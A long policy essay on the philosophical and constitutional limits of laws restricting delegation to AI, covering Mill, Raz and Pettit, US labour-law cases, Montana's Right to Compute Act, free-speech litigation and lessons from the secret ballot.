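The benefits office is an easy case for Mill, since its AI system's mistakes affect claimants. In *On Liberty*, he argued that people should be free to do as they please in their own affairs, but not "in acting for another", and that the state must watch over any power it lets one person hold over others. He was thinking of husbands and parents, but the point applies equally to judges, officials and employers.

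It is harder to say whether falling behind a rival counts as harm. The economist Robert Frank argues that it does, because when a reward depends on rank, one person can rise only if another falls, and everybody can spend more and more just to stay in place. Mill seems to disagree. He held that people who lose out in a crowded profession or a competitive examination have no claim to protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. Yet in the same chapter he called it a serious offence for people in an overpopulated country to have large families, because the extra workers would drive down wages. He even defended laws that forbade couples to marry until they could show that they could support children. Few liberals would now agree with him, and his example shows that treating competition as harm could justify very broad restrictions.

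A narrower version of Frank's point holds. Suppose two legislators each spend $10,000 on AI systems to win the same committee seat. One of them would have won it anyway, so unless their constituents gain something, the $20,000 has no overall benefit. If two clinics each buy a system that reads scans faster, the slower clinic may lose patients, but the patients are better off. Falling behind a rival is a reason for a law only when the contest is over a fixed prize and outsiders gain little from it. The legislators' contest is a mixed case, since constituents like quick replies.

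Gradual disempowerment would harm others if it happened, but preventing harm to others is a weak reason for restricting delegation because each person contributes so little and nobody has measured the combined effect. Mill put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a prohibition and said that a presumed injury would not meet it. By that standard, the drafter can restrict an agency whose errors she can document, but not delegation in general.

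### Preserving the conditions of autonomy

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought the state should care whether people can run their own lives. Philopedia's *The Morality of Freedom*, a guide to his 1986 book, lists the conditions for doing so as options, mental abilities and independence. Delegation to AI can damage all three. An office may close the counter where staff answered questions, people may lose the habit of judging for themselves, and a system may steer its users without their noticing. Delegation can also help, for instance when someone who can't afford a lawyer gets legal advice from an AI.

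Wall thinks autonomy requires a person to keep directing her life, not merely to have chosen it once. On his view, someone who contentedly let an AI system manage everything would lack autonomy, even if she had freely chosen to do so. But he treats autonomy as one good among several, and he admits that protecting it is in tension with eagerly welcoming new technology.

None of this justifies a ban on private use. According to the abstract of Raz's chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), his view is compatible with the harm principle because it avoids coercion and focuses on maintaining the conditions in which people can choose. A government could pay for a staffed counter beside the automated one and leave people free to use either. Mill thought governments should more often set up a public service alongside private ones without forbidding the private ones.

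Mill also believed that people keep their judgment by using it. If they left their common affairs to an abler governing body, he thought, they would become like a flock of sheep, and the government would have less interest in their welfare than a shepherd has in his flock's. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar from AI. But Mill was warning against a powerful state bureaucracy, and he would have been alarmed to see his words used to justify a large new one.

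### Preventing domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines unfreedom as being under someone else's power, whether or not anyone uses that power. On his definition, as set out in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow and the slave would have no recourse.

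This is a reply to the critic who said that delegating to a faithful agent loses nothing. Even if an excellent AI-run state treated people well, they would still depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it. Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already put users in a mild version of this position, because the companies behind them can shape what users see and do, and users have little power to hold those companies to account.

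Hamilton also reports a contrary argument by the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm might reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will of its own and removes the discretion of officials who may be tired, hungry or proud. For a bank's loan algorithm to reduce domination, for example, they say customers must be able to challenge its decisions and the bank's officials must answer to citizens.

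With that condition, the two sides nearly agree. An AI system that refuses a disability claim need not dominate the claimant if she can appeal to an official who will reconsider her case and is accountable for the result. A human caseworker whom nobody can overrule, by contrast, does dominate her. The danger is unaccountable control, so a law meant to prevent domination should require accountability whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

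Pettit's definition is hard to apply to the early stages of gradual disempowerment, when no one in particular has gained power over anyone else. It becomes easier to apply later, if owners and officials control systems that no longer need the public's labour or consent. But by then, the people who would have to pass the law may be the ones it is meant to restrain.

### What the dissenter can say

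The legislator who likes her AI system never agreed to give it up. In an example of Nozick's, some neighbours start a public-address system and assign each resident one day a year to run the broadcasts. A man who has enjoyed listening refuses when his day comes. Nozick thought the man owed them nothing, because people cannot give someone a benefit he didn't ask for and then demand something in return. The legislator could likewise say that her colleagues' relief from competition doesn't oblige her to give up her AI system.

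The drafter can't answer her by appealing to a shared wish, because she doesn't share it. If few members feel as she does, the best response is to leave them alone, which is Mill's first preference. If exempting her would make the others resume delegating, her choice affects them, and the drafter has to defend the law as a way of preventing harm. A shorter answer in her case is that she holds her vote and office for her constituents. They may decide, through the laws their representatives make, which parts of the work she has to do herself. The dissenter's objection keeps its full force for a private person using AI to plan a holiday, because that person holds nothing on anyone else's behalf.

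A second worry is that "competition forced me" could justify almost any law. Shopkeepers could say it about Sunday opening, and accountants could once have said it about spreadsheets. *The Limits of Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the search for principled limits "an elusive task", which offers little hope of a formula for settling such cases. The drafter can still rule out many bad laws by asking who would bear the burden of the restriction. If law firms wanted to stop using AI, the burden would fall on their clients. Mill had another test, which is less precise but still useful. He thought that hardly any benefit could justify prohibiting an act unless people of ordinary good intentions could come to believe that they ought not to want to do it. Many people could come to believe this about letting a machine pass a prison sentence, but few could believe it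 about using a spreadsheet.

Some recent writers on AI agents claim that delegating is itself a liberty. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person entitled to use an online service should normally be free to use it through an AI agent. It compares the agent to a web browser, and to a relative who decides for a patient too ill to speak, where blocking the relative also blocks the patient. The paper would allow restrictions only in proportion to concrete risks, shown by actual incidents or by safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur, and not by speculation.

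They set this standard for companies that block agents from their websites, and one of the six authors works at Imbue, an AI company. But a state has more power over people than a website does, so it should meet a standard at least as strict. A general limit on personal delegation, justified by gradual disempowerment, would not meet that standard today.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, defend a more qualified right. They model a bargain among a user, the maker of her AI agent and an online platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, the user and the maker invest too little in making the agent work well, because the platform could wait until they have spent the money and then demand a share. If the user has an unconditional right to use her agent on the platform, the maker invests too little in safety, because other people bear some of the losses when the agent fails.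 Zhang and Xu prefer to protect only agents that meet a checkable standard, which includes the user's authorization, her power to revoke it, and records that others can audit. They do not estimate these effects in any real market.

Both arguments start from something that the user is already entitled to do. Pattison and colleagues say that the agent needs no new right because it exercises the user's. By the same reasoning, the argument does not cover powers that are not the user's own. A judge may have an AI agent renew her magazine subscription, but she has no personal right to sentence people that she could pass on to it. Similarly, a juror cannot send a friend to the trial in her place, even if the friend would do the job much better.

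The remaining objection is that a restriction would hurt the people who have the most to gain from AI agents. Pattison and colleagues point out that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that the rich already get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Someone with a disability may be unable to claim a benefit without an agent to fill in the forms. A ban with medical exemptions would make such people prove their condition to keep a tool that others had lost, and it would not help a poor applicant who is merely bad at paperwork. It is better to restrict public offices than the people who deal with them. A claimant could use any AI system she likes to write her appeal, but the agency would need a human being to decide it. A new member of parliament who cannot afford aides has a similar complaint, and the fair answer is to pay for some staff for her before taking the AI system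 away.

### How wide a law each reason supports

| Reason | Restrictions it can support | Restrictions it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a shared wish | Rules that a parliament or profession adopts for its own members, with exemptions for dissenters where the rule can survive them | A national ban justified by a poll |
| Preventing harm to others | Conditions on delegating power over other people, and bans where errors are grave; limits on contests for a fixed prize that do outsiders no good | Protection from rivals who serve the public better; limits on private use for the user's own good |
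| Preserving autonomy | A guaranteed human alternative in essential services; a right to leave that no contract can remove | Making adults decide things for themselves |
| Preventing domination | A right to challenge decisions before someone with the power to change them; bans where no such challenge could work | Bans on systems whose controllers already answer to the people affected |

A law is safest when more than one of these reasons supports it. A rule that a human must decide every refusal of disability benefits prevents harm and domination, and it would still be justified even if every official in the agency opposed it. A rule that legislators must draft their own amendments is justified mostly by their shared wish for it, so it should lapse or loosen if they change their minds. None of these reasons supports a ban on asking a chatbot whether to get divorced.

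*On Liberty* suggests another way to keep a law narrow. Mill regarded selling to the public as a social act, so he thought a legislature could regulate how firms treat their workers, or stop them from cheating customers, without violating his principle of liberty, though such laws might still be mistaken. He objected much more to laws that made a product impossible to buy, because they took away the buyer's freedom. A drafter can follow him by regulating how banks, employers and ministries use AI while leaving the systems on sale.

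None of the four reasons justifies stopping any one person from delegating in a way that harms nobody in particular, even if millions of people doing so could together lose much of their influence over society. The drafter can still act where the loss would take effect, such as at an agency that no longer employs anyone able to overrule its software.

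## Passing the tests that courts apply

A rule that a liberal can defend may still lose in court. American judges once struck down laws on working hours because the workers had agreed to the hours. The Supreme Court took about forty years to abandon that position, and the reasons it accepted during that time are useful to anyone drafting a limit on delegation. Today's challengers rely less on freedom of contract than on free speech, conflicts with federal law and, in Montana, a new right to use computers.

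### From Holden to Darby

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. In the 1890s the Supreme Court began to interpret "liberty" to include the freedom to make contracts, so an employer could challenge a limit on working hours by pointing to his workers' consent.

The first such challenge failed in *Holden v. Hardy* (1898). Utah had limited work in mines and smelters to eight hours a day, and convicted Albert Holden, a mine operator, of employing a man underground for ten. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice Henry Brown wrote that mining was dangerous and that workers did not bargain with employers as equals, since those who feared dismissal accepted hours they thought harmful. He added that the state kept an interest in a worker's welfare, "however reckless he may be". Justices David Brewer and Rufus Peckham dissented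 without giving reasons.

Seven years later, in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), Peckham wrote for the five-to-four majority that struck down New York's limit on bakers' hours of ten a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, had broken the limit twice. Peckham held that baking was not an especially unhealthy trade, that bakers could look after themselves, and that shorter hours did not make the bread any cleaner. Justice John Harlan's dissent cited medical evidence that flour dust harmed bakers' lungs, and argued that the legislature should decide when experts disagreed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the majority was reading an economic theory into the Constitution. He wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a book that opposed most state interference.

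After *Lochner*, defenders of these laws brought more evidence. Oregon had limited women in factories and laundries to ten hours of work a day, and it prosecuted Curt Muller, a Portland laundry owner, for breaking the limit. Louis Brandeis defended the law with a brief of more than a hundred pages, nearly all of it reports by doctors and factory inspectors. The Court upheld the law unanimously in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908). Justice Brewer, who had dissented in *Holden*, wrote the opinion. He relied on women's supposed dependence on men and their role as mothers, and no court should accept that reasoning now.

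*Bunting v. Oregon* (1917) concerned a ten-hour limit for men and women in mills and factories, with up to three more hours allowed at time and a half. A foreman at a flour mill had kept a man at work for thirteen hours without the extra pay. He argued that the law did nothing for health, but the Court replied that he had offered no facts to show this, so the burden of proof had moved to the challenger. Three justices dissented without an opinion, and the majority did not mention *Lochner*.

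The Court still struck down a minimum wage for women in 1923. It reversed itself, by five to four, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid in Washington state, had sued for the difference between her pay and the state minimum. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the Constitution does not speak of freedom of contract". He also argued that low wages affect people outside the contract, because taxpayers make up the difference when employers pay less than workers can live on. He called this "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that the meaning of the Constitution does not change with economic conditions, and that women were as able as men to make their own contracts.

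*United States v. Darby* (1941) comes closest to the idea of a collective trap. Federal prosecutors charged Fred Darby, who made lumber in Georgia, with paying less than the national minimum wage and shipping the lumber to other states. A unanimous Court held that Congress could stop employers from using low labor standards to undercut competitors elsewhere. It overruled a five-to-four decision from 1918 that had left such matters to the states, even when children did the work. By then the justices treated the freedom-of-contract objection as settled.

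American courts have since upheld ordinary economic rules if a legislature could reasonably have thought that they would serve a legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court let Oklahoma forbid opticians to fit old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, though it conceded that the requirement might often be wasteful. A law that requires a qualified human to approve what a machine could do would probably pass the same test. The test is so lenient that a rule whose main effect was to protect the qualified humans' income would also pass.

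### Pollock v. Williams

In October 1942 James Pollock, a labourer in Florida, took a $5 advance from an employer and then did not do the work he had promised. Florida made it a crime to take such an advance with intent to defraud, and treated the failure to work as evidence of that intent. Pollock pleaded guilty without a lawyer. The judge fined him $100, which he could not pay, so he faced sixty days in jail.

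The Supreme Court ruled for him, seven to two, in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and an 1867 federal statute forbids forcing anyone to work off a debt, even if he agreed to it at the start. People may still choose to work off a debt, but they must remain free to quit, and if they do, the creditor can sue only for money.

Justice Robert Jackson argued that this freedom matters to other workers too. A worker's usual defence against bad pay or treatment is to change employers. If he cannot leave, Jackson wrote, there is "no power below to redress and no incentive above to relieve" harsh conditions. Standards then fall for everyone who competes with him for work.

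Florida replied that the rule of evidence had played no part in the case, because Pollock had pleaded guilty to the fraud. Jackson thought the rule might well have led him to plead guilty, since a defendant who expects to lose has little reason to fight. Justice Stanley Reed, joined by Chief Justice Harlan Stone, dissented on this point. They thought that a state may punish fraud, and that the Court should have waited for a case in which prosecutors had used the rule.

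The Thirteenth Amendment protects people from forced labour, so it does not void a software contract. But Jackson's reasoning gives legislatures another argument for voiding terms that stop customers from taking decisions back from an AI vendor. Such a statute should cover only new and renewed contracts, because the Constitution also limits a state's power to undo existing ones. Jackson's answer to Florida also shows that a rule of evidence can defeat the rule it serves. A law that accepted a manager's signature as proof that a human had decided might defeat its own requirement that a human decide.

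### Proportionality, and a rule on dismissals

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere apply a stricter test to legislation than the one in *Lee Optical*. Under their four-stage proportionality test, a limit on a right must have a legitimate aim, help achieve that aim, be no stricter than needed, and do enough good to justify the harm it causes.

Germany's Constitutional Court gave an early example of proportionality review in 1958. Bavaria had refused a pharmacist a licence because his town already had enough pharmacies, and argued that too much competition would lead to careless sales of drugs. The court accepted public health as an aim but thought that Bavaria could regulate drug sales directly, without keeping newcomers out. Judges have since applied proportionality well beyond commerce. In 2000, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a broad ban on private tutoring, and in 2018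 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a duty on top athletes to report their whereabouts.

Suppose a European country bars firms from leaving the decision to dismiss an employee to AI alone. A firm that already does this claims that the rule violates its freedom to conduct a business.

**Legitimate aim.** Protecting employees from arbitrary dismissal satisfies this test, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already lists protection against unjustified dismissal. Preserving the jobs of personnel managers would be a weaker aim. A court might accept preventing gradual disempowerment as an aim, but this would make the next stage harder, because the government would need some evidence that the rule helps. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed before scientists could prove that the drug endangered people, but it said that a purely hypothetical risk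 would not have been enough.

To pass the **suitability** test, the rule has to help employees. It does so if a manager reviews the case and can refuse to dismiss, but not if she only forwards the system's message. Exempting government employers would also raise doubts about whether the state took its own aim seriously.

**Necessity.** The firm will propose a milder rule, such as one that lets the AI dismiss people but allows them to appeal to a human afterwards. That would burden the firm less, but it would not protect the employee equally well, because she goes without wages while she waits. The firm has a better case if the rule also stops AI from collecting attendance records or drafting a recommendation, so the drafter should allow those uses.

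**Balance.** If the firm has 2,000 employees and dismisses 100 a year, and a proper review takes a manager three hours at €50 an hour, the rule costs €15,000 a year, or €7.50 per employee. That is little compared with a wrongful loss of livelihood. If the rule also covered shift schedules, with 220 shifts per employee each year and five minutes for each, managers would spend about 36,700 hours a year, costing more than €1.8 million, on decisions that an employee can often get changed the next day. The extended rule would probably fail the balance test.

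Critics object that this last stage makes judges compare things that have no common measure, and the figures cover only one side of the comparison. Still, the rule on dismissals has a precedent. A 2024 EU directive requires a human to make any decision to end the contract of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a delivery rider. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

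### The right to compute

In most of the United States, courts would apply only the lenient test for economic laws to the same rule. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) sets a stricter test for government actions that restrict people's ability "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". The restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts normally reserve this test, known as strict scrutiny, for laws that burden basic rights such as speech. On paper, the act protects software more strongly than *Lochner* protected bakers' contracts.

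The Act's definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, algorithms and machine learning, and a compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public". The Act gives four examples of such interests, including stopping fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes, but the list is not complete. It also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deploying the system. An earlier version of the bill's title called for shutdown capabilities instead.

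A firm in Montana could argue that a rule on dismissals restricts the intended use of its personnel software. The state could answer that it is regulating dismissals, as it has since 1987, when it began requiring good cause to dismiss workers who have finished probation. The state could also argue that the Act protects only "lawful purposes", and that dismissal by AI alone would no longer be lawful. A court may well reject this second argument, since the same reasoning would exempt any ban from the Act.

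The Act's effect also depends on who makes the rule. A legislature can amend its own statute, so a later Montana law could state that it applies despite the right to compute. A city council or state agency cannot override the Act this way. But the Act also declares that the right is already part of the Montana constitution's protection of property and expression. If the state's courts agreed, the legislature could not remove the right by ordinary law. The Act does not clearly protect an agency's own use of AI, because it refers to private ownership and use.

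Other states have been slower to follow than the publicity suggests. ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, offers every other state the same text in its *Right to Compute Act*.

| State | Progress |
|---|---|
| Montana | In force since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | The House passed a bill in March 2026, and the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The House had earlier killed a constitutional amendment |
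| Ohio | A House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, the last step listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* |
| South Carolina | Legislators have introduced a bill |

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but explicitly exempt the legislature. It would also treat rules on how public employees use AI as a compelling interest, so an agency could still require its caseworkers to decide claims themselves.

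Barkley and Chinault argue for these laws in *Right to Compute Explained*. They want the state to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing power, and they accept human override requirements for critical infrastructure. A rule on dismissals seems to fit that approach, but the drafter should expect a challenge even if the rule is narrow. Barkley and Chinault count Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, as an infringement because it placed extra duties on businesses for using software.

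### Free speech

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. The first court to face the question, in a Florida mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death, was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, as Lyons reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026). The parties later settled. Lyons thinks much chatbot output deserves protection, as does TechFreedom in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions weaken the case for protection, especially against child-safety rules, because chatbots respond to individual users and are not public squares.

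The drafter can avoid most of this dispute by regulating what people do with an AI system's output. For example, the law could let the system write "dismiss this employee" and only stop the firm from treating those words as a dismissal. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which the state lost, that rules aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally.

Laws aimed at content have done badly in court. California let people sue over deceptive election material, and a federal court agreed that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. But AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains that the law went well beyond fraud and defamation because it did not require actual harm. In January 2026, a judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii, finding that it discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

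States have done better when defending rules about products, though the wins are less secure than they look. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Minnesota's ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people, and the US Justice Department took its side (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September 2026 the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed. In August a California judge declined to block limits on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). That reasoning could help a state defend rules on automated ranking, if higher courts accept it.

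Even a duty to disclose can raise a speech problem, because it compels a company to speak. xAI has challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a judge left the law in force in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is now on appeal. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* predicts that courts will apply an intermediate test to most disclosure rules. The state would have to show that a rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

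A ban on asking a chatbot for private advice would be the hardest restriction to defend in court. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and such a ban would restrict what adults may read in their own homes.

### State law against federal law

A valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. So far, the federal government has tried to preempt state AI laws mostly without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where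 they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

EPIC has the stronger legal argument, because an order to file lawsuits does not change any state's law and a policy statement does not bind courts. But pressure can lead a state to change its law even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices.

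Congress could change this. A bipartisan draft in June would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same two sponsors' FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would not affect state rules for those who deploy or use AI, and in November one sponsor proposed letting more protective state laws stand. A state rule on dismissals binds employers, so it would probably survive either version.

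Opponents can also argue that a state may not burden trade between states, even where Congress has not legislated. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, applies this argument to AI models, because a developer that cannot build a separate model for each state must follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. This is a serious objection to state rules on how companies train models, but it has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The objection barely applies to a rule about who may dismiss a worker in the state.

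### Safe and exposed restrictions

None of these American AI rulings concerned a law that reserves a decision for a human, so the judgments below are predictions.

| Restriction | Outlook | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A state's own agencies must have a human decide benefit claims | Safest | A state cannot bind federal offices |
| Firms must have a human decide dismissals | Safe in most places | Right-to-compute claims in Montana, above all against a city or agency rule |
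| Customers may take back decisions from an AI vendor | Safe for new contracts | Claims that the law impairs existing contracts |
| Firms must disclose that they use AI, or how they trained it | Fairly safe | Compelled speech, especially for detailed disclosures |
| AI developers must accept outside audits | Exposed | A federal statute |
| AI may not produce misleading political content | Very exposed | Strict scrutiny of limits on political speech |
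| Adults may not ask AI for private advice | Most exposed | The right to receive information, and proportionality in Europe |

Rules are more likely to pass these tests if they specify an act that affects someone else and the body responsible for that act. Like the four liberal reasons for restriction, such rules leave most private use of AI alone.

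## Choosing which decisions to reserve for humans

A law is safer in court if it names a particular act, so the drafter has to choose which decisions to reserve for humans. A reserved decision is one that the law says a human must make, even if everyone involved would accept an AI making it. Democracies have long had a similar rule for voting. A citizen may not sell her vote, even if she needs the money and the buyer is willing.

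### The market for votes

Before 1872, a British voter gave his name to a clerk and said aloud whom he supported, while the candidates' agents listened. According to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*, landlords threatened to evict tenants who voted against their wishes, mill owners controlled their workers' votes, and candidates paid cash for votes. The two candidates in an 1830 Liverpool by-election allegedly spent more than £100,000 between them on bribes. In a close contest, a voter who held out until the last moments could sometimes get £100 or more.

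Mill nonetheless defended open voting, arguing that a voter has a duty to consider the public interest and should therefore vote "under the eye and criticism of the public" (quoted in Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016, *An Introduction to Special Issue*). Most adults could not vote at the time, and open voting let them put pressure on those who could. In 1828 it helped Ireland's disenfranchised Catholics get Daniel O'Connell elected.

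Mill's point about duty explains why a vote is not the voter's to sell. But publicity mainly helps control people who have power, and a tenant facing eviction has very little. Modern democracies usually have citizens vote in secret and their representatives vote in public. A drafter who reserves decisions for judges or officials should treat them like representatives and put their names on record.

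### A promise that nobody can check

Under the Ballot Act of 1872, British voters marked a printed paper alone and dropped it in a box. The political scientist Stein Rokkan, whom Teorell and colleagues quote, thought a secret ballot must let voters hide their choice from people they fear and prevent them from proving it to people they want to tell. The ban on proof limits voters' freedom, but their privacy depends on it. If tenants could choose to show their marked papers, a landlord would ask to see them and suspect anyone who refused.

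The ban on proof also ruins the market for votes, without the state having to watch any voter. Suppose a vote is worth £10 to a candidate. He will pay up to that much for each vote if he can see how people vote. When he can't, people can take his money and vote as they like, so he will pay at most £5 if he expects only half of them to keep their word, and nothing if he expects none of them to.

The political scientist Christopher Kam found a similar pattern in British election petitions, the complaints that parties filed about corrupt contests. He studied 500 elections between 1820 and 1906 and, according to Teorell and colleagues, estimated that the secret ballot halved the price of a bribe. One reason the price did not fall further may be that illiterate voters still told a clerk their choice, often with party agents in the room.

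### What the buyers did next

Election agents who watched the first secret by-election, at Pontefract in August 1872, thought bribery would still be perfectly possible, according to the History of Parliament's *‘Watched with considerable curiosity’* (2013). They were right. Kam found that once voting was secret, candidates spent a larger share of their money on food and drink, and on paying likely supporters to turn up. At the 1880 general election they also hired crowds of clerks and messengers who did no work. *Tackling the problem of electoral corruption* (Rix, 2024) reports that 18 members of parliament lost their seats for corruption after that election, and that royal commissions named 9,000 guilty people in just eight constituencies.

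Parliament responded in 1883 with the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act. The Act capped what candidates could spend, limited the number of paid election workers and banned payments for taking voters to the polls. A candidate guilty of corruption could not stand anywhere for seven years, or ever again in the same constituency, according to UK Parliament's *Corrupt and Illegal Practices Act, 1883*. Many members welcomed the cap because they had found it hard to refuse supporters who expected them to spend as freely as their opponents.

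Candidates' declared spending per vote fell from 18 shillings and 9 pence in 1880 to 4 shillings and 5 pence in 1885. Part of this fall came from a separate reform that enlarged the electorate by about 80 per cent, but total spending also fell, by 41 per cent. After 1885, petitions unseated no more than five members at any one election. Rix (2025), in *A ‘revolution’ in electioneering?*, warns that this number may understate corruption, since petitions were expensive and two corrupt parties might agree not to accuse each other. Spending also moved to activities the Act did not cover. Pressure groups paid for posters and meetings that didn't count towards a candidate's limit, and members gave money to cricket clubs and chapels in their constituencies.

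American parties used to print their own ballots in distinctive sizes and colours, so anyone at the polling place could see which party's ballot a voter handed in. In 1888 Massachusetts became the first state to adopt a uniform official ballot for all its elections, and the other states gradually followed. Heckelman (1995) estimates in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates* that secrecy lowered turnout in elections for governor by 7 percentage points, after allowing for other changes in election law.

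A model in Aidt and Jensen (2015), *From Open to Secret Ballot*, shows how this could happen without the reform deterring anyone who wanted to vote for its own sake. Voting costs each person $c$ in time and trouble. The satisfaction people get from it varies evenly between 0 and 1, and under open voting they also expect a bribe worth $b$ to them. People vote if the satisfaction and the bribe together are at least $c$, so the share who vote is

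$$1 - c + b.$$

Secrecy removes $b$. If $c$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.07, turnout falls from 77 to 70 per cent, and everyone who stops voting had voted only because they were paid.

The real decline probably had other causes as well. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) finds that turnout fell in states whose new ballots grouped candidates by office, but not in states whose ballots listed them by party. Both ballots were secret, so the layout seems to have mattered, perhaps because a ballot grouped by office was harder to use. When Brazil introduced an official ballot in 1955, invalid votes rose, presumably because many poor voters could not read it.

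Some parties also began paying people not to vote, since party workers could easily check who had stayed away but couldn't see how anyone voted inside the booth. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, compared New York's turnout between 1870 and 1916 with newspaper stories about its elections. After the reform, newspapers reported less vote buying and more payments to stay home.

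Vote buying may have been dying out anyway. Aidt and Jensen find that rising incomes and education had already made votes more expensive, and that this helped bring about the secret ballot. But Chile is good evidence that secrecy has an effect of its own. After it adopted an official ballot in 1958, right-wing parties lost support in the countryside and the price of land fell, because buying an estate no longer brought control of its tenants' votes.

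### What carries over to AI

Lawmakers can borrow the secret ballot's principle of making a forbidden bargain worthless, but they can't simply copy the secrecy. Secrecy deters vote buying because the buyer can't confirm that he got what he paid for. An insurer that lets software refuse claims saves the cost of a doctor whether or not anyone can prove it, so secrecy would only help the insurer. If the law instead treated any refusal not made by a doctor as void, the insurer would have to pay for the treatment and would gain nothing by leaving the doctor out.

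Whoever drafts the rule should also expect people to evade it in whatever way remains easy, as political parties did when they paid people not to vote. An insurer barred from using software to refuse treatment could use it to delay treatment until the patient gives up. So the rule has to cover the closest substitutes from the start.

Finally, the rules on voting reserve very little for humans. A voter may ask a chatbot which candidate to support and then do what it recommends. The law only requires her to cast the vote herself, in a way that leaves her unable to prove to a vote buyer how she voted. It could not regulate how she makes up her mind without intruding on her thoughts and conversations.

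### Four criteria

The vote suggests four criteria for choosing other decisions to reserve.

**It affects other people's rights.** When an official decides a disability claim, the claimant has a right to a proper decision. Merely affecting someone is not enough. A woman's decision to leave her husband affects him deeply, but he has no right to demand that she make it without a chatbot's advice.

**Some decisions let people hold those in power to account.** Citizens can remove governments by voting, and juries can refuse to convict people whom the government wants punished. If an AI system made these decisions, whoever controlled it would be judging their own conduct. This would be a problem even if the system never made a mistake.

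The third criterion is that the decision is **hard to reverse**. A court can release a wrongly sentenced prisoner but can't give back the years served. Launching nuclear weapons is the extreme case, though a rule reserving that decision for humans also depends on what other countries do.

**The skill would disappear.** A benefits office without practised caseworkers can't easily take the work back from its software. Keeping caseworkers in practice may justify reserving only some of the cases. Suppose an office receives 44,000 claims a year and needs 20 competent caseworkers, each of whom must decide 200 claims a year to stay in practice. It could assign 4,000 claims to them at random and leave the rest to software, provided no other criterion ruled this out.

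These criteria shouldn't all have equal weight. Getting a tattoo is hard to reverse and most drivers have forgotten how to read a paper map, but neither fact gives the state a reason to interfere. A sensible rule is to reserve a decision for humans only if it affects others' rights or helps to hold power to account, and only if it is also hard to reverse or delegating it would make people lose a skill they need.

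| Decision | Others' rights | Accountability | Hard to reverse | Skill at risk | Reserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in an election | Yes | Yes | Until the next election | Possibly | Yes |
| Passing a prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing a disability claim | Yes | Partly | Often | Yes | Yes |
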